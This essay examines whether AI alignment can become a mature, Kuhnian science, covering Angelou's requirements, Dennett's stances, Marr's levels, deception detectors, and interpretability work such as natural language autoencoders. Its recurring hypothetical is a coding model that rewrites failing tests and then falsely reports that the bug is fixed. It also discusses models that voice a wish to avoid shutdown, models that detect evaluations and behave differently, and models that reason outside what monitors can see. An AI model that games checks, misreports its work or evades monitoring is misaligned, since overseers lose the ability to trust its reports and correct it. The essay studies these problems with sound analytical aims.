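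Hibbert builds her alternative on the work of the philosopher Dudley Shapere. Scientists rely on background considerations, including theories, methods, goals and ideas of what a good explanation is. When relying on one of these repeatedly leads to success, it becomes internal to the science, and scientists can use it as a reason for or against new ideas. Other considerations become external. Newton appealed to God to explain why the planets' motions stay in order, which was an acceptable scientific reason at the time. It stopped being acceptable after physicists found that their laws could explain this. A science matures as it accumulates internal considerations, so maturity is a matter of degree and has little to do with age.

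On this account, unity is one consideration among others. Physicists had good reason to value it after they unified electricity and magnetism. Hibbert thinks psychologists borrowed the standard from physics before it had proved useful in psychology, though she allows that it still might.

Hibbert's argument applies to other requirements on Angelou's list besides unity. Angelou takes all nine from Kuhn, who drew mainly on the history of physics, astronomy and chemistry. Quantitative laws served physicists well, but alignment researchers don't yet know whether looking for them will help. By her reasoning, they should treat the demand for laws as a suggestion to try.

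The methodological lesson that passing a test isn't enough is more plausibly internal to alignment. Researchers learned it from studying models, and Anthropic and METR now use it as a reason for caution. Alignment researchers can accept it whatever they think about agency.

Hibbert's account is also hard to apply to alignment, because a track record takes repeated trials. Adam Shimi has compared alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Researchers can build a record on current models, but they need further reason to think it applies to much more capable ones, and they may not get many attempts if a failure is catastrophic.

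Shimi has also argued against giving the whole field a single paradigm. He splits the problem of making AIs well-behaved into what sort of AIs people will build and what "well-behaved" means. He compares research on the first question to natural science and research on the second to theoretical computer science, and thinks each needs its own paradigm, with solutions drawing on both. He argues that a single paradigm about agency might take decades or centuries to produce useful answers, and that settling on one definition of the problem now would be premature. When a reader objected that this was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, Shimi largely agreed.

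In a later post he complained that Kuhn and other philosophers of science had looked for a few rules that would apply everywhere. Physicists often succeed by guessing that a simple function underlies their data, but he sees no reason to expect simple functions to underlie advanced machine learning. This is a reason to doubt that alignment should imitate physics.

Angelou could accept most of this without changing her list, because none of the nine items mentions unity. Several frameworks could each be used to train researchers, define problems and make predictions. Unity matters more when a developer has to decide whether to release a model. If one framework implies that the model is safe and another that it isn't, the developer needs a way to settle the conflict, even if researchers keep both frameworks.

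The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa offers a more practical test of whether an approach deserves to become a paradigm. He reads Kuhn as saying that a paradigm wins by solving problems that rival camps already think are important, so he says researchers should find out what those problems are and solve them with their own methods. Kwa names five people whose camps researchers would need to impress, from Nate Soares, who is associated with agent foundations, to David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks. He contrasts this with John Wentworth's advice that researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field should spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking to one another.

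RLHF probably fails Kwa's test, since many researchers in agent foundations never thought making chatbots helpful was the important problem. A reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested would be more likely to pass, because people who disagree about what agency is could still use it. But Kwa's test assumes that the camps would recognise a solution. If their standards of success differ, someone has to do part of the explaining that Wentworth recommends.

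### What the 2025 chapter adds

In the seminar paper, Angelou described AI safety as a paradigm emerging within computer science. In her summary of the 2025 chapter, she argues that alignment needs its own paradigm because the research it requires goes beyond the usual aims of machine learning. She says it would require both metascientific projects and breakthroughs in normative and applied ethics.

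The dispute over Anthropic's report supports the first part of this. Machine learning researchers usually count a method as successful when it improves results on a test. Alignment researchers also have to ask whether a model got a good result for the wrong reason, which they can't determine from better scores alone.

The demand for ethics is harder to fit with her nine requirements. If alignment only means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, an engineer could succeed at it without knowing which goals are good. Ethics becomes necessary when people want different things, or want something harmful, and someone has to decide what the system should do. But normative ethics is unlikely to provide stable solutions and agreed standards. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether consequences alone make an act right, and if they must agree before alignment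 can have a paradigm, it may never have one.

Applied ethics is more promising. After the Nuremberg trials, doctors and lawmakers gradually made informed consent a standard for medical experiments, although philosophers still disagreed about the moral theory behind it. Alignment researchers could use similar standards to decide whose instructions a system should follow and when it should refuse.

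## How the field could get there: concepts, experiments and explanations of model behaviour

Angelou's nine requirements describe a mature science but not how to build one. To help build it, the seminar paper proposes two projects for philosophers: clarifying concepts such as agency and intelligence, and studying what neural networks are and why they work so well.

### Whether philosophy can speed up a science

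Angelou's main example of conceptual clarification is agent foundations. Without a clear idea of what an agent is, researchers can't tell which AI systems their mathematical models describe. Some definitions count a thermostat as an agent because it acts to keep a room at a set temperature.

Angelou raises the objection that philosophers have rarely accelerated a science by clarifying its concepts. Doing so, she writes, would require philosophers to work as scientists and scientists to become more philosophical. She replies that scientists have often acknowledged needing philosophy to ask the right questions, and she cites Karl Popper's view that philosophy and science share a single method, rational discussion. AI researchers and philosophers also share many concepts, such as goals, knowledge and belief.

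This reply shows that philosophy can be useful to scientists, but the objection was about speed. One of Angelou's examples is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Philosophers have argued about it since 1950, and it's hard to name an AI system that anyone built sooner as a result. Albert Einstein would have been a better example. In 1905 he asked what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, and his answer became part of special relativity. He later credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach with helping him. But Einstein was a physicist working on a problem in physics, so his case mostly supports Angelou's condition that the same people do both the philosophy and the science.

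Angelou begins her case for studying neural networks with the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who argued in the early 2000s that generic neural networks couldn't do several things that human thought requires, such as embedding one thought in another. She overstates when she writes that recent machine learning proved all of these claims false, because Pinker's complaint was about networks with no special structure, and language models have quite a lot of it. Still, engineers found out what networks could do by building bigger and better ones, and in 2022 there was no consensus on why they worked. Angelou expects an explanation of why they work to be part of the foundation of the AI safety paradigm.

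### Theory, experiment and engineering

Angelou was more pessimistic about philosophy in the royal road post of September 2022 than in the seminar paper. She finished the paper after the post, since it cites research from November 2022, and she may have become more hopeful in between. But the two differ mostly in emphasis. In the seminar paper she repeats that faster progress has always required more empirical work, and she says only that philosophical projects "could be conducive" to a paradigm. In the post she limits her pessimism to what epistemology, the study of knowledge, can do "right now".

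The two texts are also about different kinds of philosophy. A general theory of how scientists make discoveries might be useless to alignment researchers, while a good definition of agency might help them a lot.

Angelou's call for more experiments is hard to reconcile with her claim, in the same post, that work without a prior theory is engineering. The two are consistent if "theory" means just enough concepts and assumptions to design an experiment, like the ones Coulomb had when he built his balance. Researchers could then start with a rough idea of deception, test models for it, and improve the idea. But engineers have that much theory too, so this reading nearly erases her distinction between science and engineering. If "theory" instead means a full account of agency, the distinction is clear, but recommending experiments now makes little sense.

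A commenter on LessWrong would rather drop the Kuhnian frame and learn from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. The commenter mainly argues that AI safety researchers want to produce a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and that they mostly agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it. Kuhn, by contrast, wrote largely about sciences that aim at discovery, whose practitioners can disagree even about what progress is. The commenter also expects theories of AI agents to resemble biology more than physics. Researchers would understand the broad picture fairly early, and most of the work would be finding the exact mechanisms.

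Apollo is a favourable example for engineering, though, because NASA's engineers already had Newton's mechanics and an agreed goal, which was to land people on the Moon and bring them back. They could also fly rockets without a crew first. After a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and carried on. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Newton's mechanics, don't yet agree on what would count as success, and may not get to redesign a very powerful system after it fails. The comparison is better for today's models, which developers can test, retrain and withdraw.

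The commenter doesn't reject Kuhn entirely, and expects his ideas to become more useful as researchers learn to measure agency and misalignment. The commenter thinks these ideas already suit interpretability better than the rest of alignment, because interpretability researchers have real systems to study.

### Intuition without a paradigm

Angelou's fly-ball analogy suggests that insights about alignment will come from intuition. In a longer paper for a PhD course, she defends what she calls the "hunch-following thesis", that scientists tend to favour the hypotheses their intuitions support. She distinguishes everyday intuitions from the ones scientists develop while learning the rules and techniques of a paradigm.

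This is a problem for alignment, which by her account has no paradigm to train researchers' intuitions, so they have to borrow them from machine learning, mathematics or ordinary life. The baseball player also had thousands of practice catches, and saw each time whether he had caught the ball. People who work with language models every day get similar feedback and can probably develop good hunches about those models. Nobody has had that practice with systems far more capable than people, so hunches about them deserve much less trust.

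Angelou warns that intuition can turn into bias. Her example is the physicist Max Planck, who she says stayed attached to the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. It's an odd choice, because Planck was one of the first prominent physicists to support special relativity, which made the ether unnecessary.

### Dennett's stances

Angelou's later dissertation applies older frameworks from philosophy and cognitive science to language models, and she describes it as groundwork for a science of how they think. She says the project is about method and doesn't depend on whether models have minds. The dissertation can be read as an attempt to give researchers some of the shared concepts and methods that she found missing in 2022.

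Suppose a developer asks a coding model to fix a program that fails its tests. The model rewrites the tests so that the program passes, then tells the developer that it has fixed the bug. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do:

- **Physical stance:** predict the system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Here that would mean following electrical signals through the chips, which is possible in principle and hopeless in practice.
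- **Design stance:** assume that the system does what its design is for. If training rewarded the model for passing tests and writing reports that people liked, one would expect passing tests and a cheerful report, whether or not the bug was gone.
- **Intentional stance:** treat the system as having beliefs, desires and goals. The model wants the developer's approval, believes the developer won't look at the tests, and chooses to mislead.

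In her 2024 essay, Angelou argued that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining language models. Developers train a model to find a solution rather than writing the solution into it, as they would with ordinary software. In practice, she said, people couldn't distinguish the best models' outputs from human ones. She borrowed Dennett's example of invading Martians. If they are clever enough to reach Earth, people should treat them as having beliefs and desires, whatever is inside them.

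Angelou's account of what "beliefs", "goals" and "desires" mean for a model is uneven. She says a model's "beliefs" come from its statistical representation of the training text, and its "goal" depends on the task. Her evidence for "desires" is that certain prompts lead a model to express a wish not to be shut down. But a model trained on enough stories about robots might express that wish without any stable tendency to resist shutdown. The word "desire" would be easier to justify if the model also acted to avoid shutdown across many situations.

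A commenter on the essay said that Angelou hadn't considered the strongest version of the design stance, which treats the training process as the designer, much as biologists treat evolution as the designer of a wing. It's more helpful to say that training shaped an image classifier to sort images than that the classifier wants to sort them, even though nobody wrote the rules it follows. Angelou seems to have moved in this direction. She mostly set the design stance aside in the 2024 essay, but her forthcoming chapter on Dennett examines how it interacts with the intentional stance.

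The coding model illustrates why the interaction matters. If training simply gave it a habit of rewriting tests, it should keep rewriting them even after the developer says that someone will review every change. If it is trying to mislead, it should stop or hide the edit better. Researchers can run that experiment, but the result may still fit both explanations, because training could have taught the model to rewrite tests only when nobody is checking. In that case, the design stance explains where the behaviour came from, and the intentional stance is a convenient way to predict when it will happen.

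### Marr's levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, divided explanation differently, into three levels. The top level describes what a system computes and why. For the coding model, one might say that it turns a request into a report the developer will accept. The algorithmic level describes how it does this, such as whether it represents the unfixed bug internally and whether that representation affects what it writes. The lowest level describes the hardware, in this case the chips.

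Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds this division useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" when researchers apply it to language models. Researchers usually have to choose where one level ends and another begins, and argue for that choice. An artificial neuron is a plausible example. A neuron in the brain belongs to the physical medium, but an artificial neuron is arithmetic that can run on many kinds of chip. One researcher could count it as part of the algorithm, and another as the medium in which the network's algorithms run.

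Marr's levels therefore can't settle every dispute about what kind of explanation someone has given. They would still help if researchers used them to state which level they mean. "The model lied" and "this part of the network produced the false sentence" can both be true, and people waste time when they treat them as competing explanations.

### Whether a deception detector needs a theory

In her 2024 essay, Angelou followed Dennett in holding that behaviour is all there is to evaluate. That view is harder to defend if models can recognise tests and behave better in them. Dennett's defenders could answer that behaviour includes what a model would do in situations nobody has tried. But researchers can't observe that behaviour, which is why many of them want to look inside the model.

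Angelou co-wrote *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* about a difficulty with this plan. Deception is an intentional description, since a deceiver has beliefs about what other people think. Interpretability researchers mostly produce algorithmic descriptions, and the authors argue that nobody knows in general how to get from one to the other. They describe several possibilities:

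- **A simple match.** One internal variable corresponds to one intentional state. Some models have a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that reliably makes them refuse a request, so researchers can read off the decision to refuse.
- **A match only for the parts.** Nothing corresponds to deception as a whole, but it breaks down into simpler states that do have simple matches.
- **Several overlapping mechanisms.** A model might represent the same fact in different ways depending on how someone phrases the question.
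- **No match to find.** A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the whole search and isn't stored in any one place.

The authors compare the last possibility to Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Looking for the deception inside a model could be the same mistake.

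Their own plan is to study the abilities that strategic deception probably needs. A model would have to represent the world, itself and its user, pursue a goal over time, and hide its reasoning. The coding model, for example, would have to register that the bug is still there and predict that the developer won't check. Researchers can look for these abilities in models that aren't deceiving anyone, so they don't have to wait for a dangerous case. The authors admit that some abilities may have no simple match either, and suggest classifiers that detect when a model uses one without explaining how it works.

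One reader complained that the post didn't explain precisely what would go wrong if researchers just built detectors. A co-author later doubted whether every detector needs a solution to the problem. For instance, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's internal activity, might work without anyone knowing why.

But someone has to label the examples, and Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and face several obstacles to collecting them. The coding model would be hard to label. If it merely has a habit of rewriting tests, labelling it deceptive would teach the detector to find the wrong thing. This is the best support for Angelou's claim that clearer concepts would help, because a vague concept of deception makes an experiment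 like this impossible to score.

### Translating internal activity into text

Two leading interpretability teams have since become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It also studies models "at different levels of abstraction", which is close to Angelou's interest in Marr. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

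Anthropic is in a hurry partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only the written reasoning will therefore miss more.

Researchers have had more success translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

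Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better with the tool than without it.

This research partly supports the expectation in the deception detector post that more algorithmic results wouldn't be enough. But full accounts may have been difficult simply because the networks are so large. Anthropic's researchers also got useful intentional descriptions, such as that Claude believed it was in a test, without first working out how beliefs relate to algorithms. That counts against the implication of "Before" in the post's title that this has to be worked out first.

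A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. The two copies could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. To improve them, researchers will have to say what makes a description of a model's "belief" correct, which is the subject of Angelou's dissertation.

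### Using AI to do the research

In the seminar paper, Angelou also suggested using AI models to advance alignment research. She proposed modest uses, such as reviewing literature, writing summaries and explaining concepts with less jargon, because she thought the models of 2022 couldn't reliably produce new insights. Her suggestion fits her view that science speeds up when people do more empirical work, since a model that can run experiments increases how much of that work gets done.

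AI now contributes far more than summaries to AI development. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up.

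The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and alignment has fewer of those. An AI system can try a thousand ways to make a program faster and keep the best one, because it can time them, but it can't pick the best of a thousand definitions of deception until researchers agree on how to score them. Without that agreement, AI may speed up work on building powerful models more than work on aligning them.

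Angelou's policy work at GovAI also dealt with automating parts of alignment research. That automation would make the coding model's behaviour more serious. If a model like that were helping to write alignment tests, it could rewrite those too, and the researchers might believe its report.
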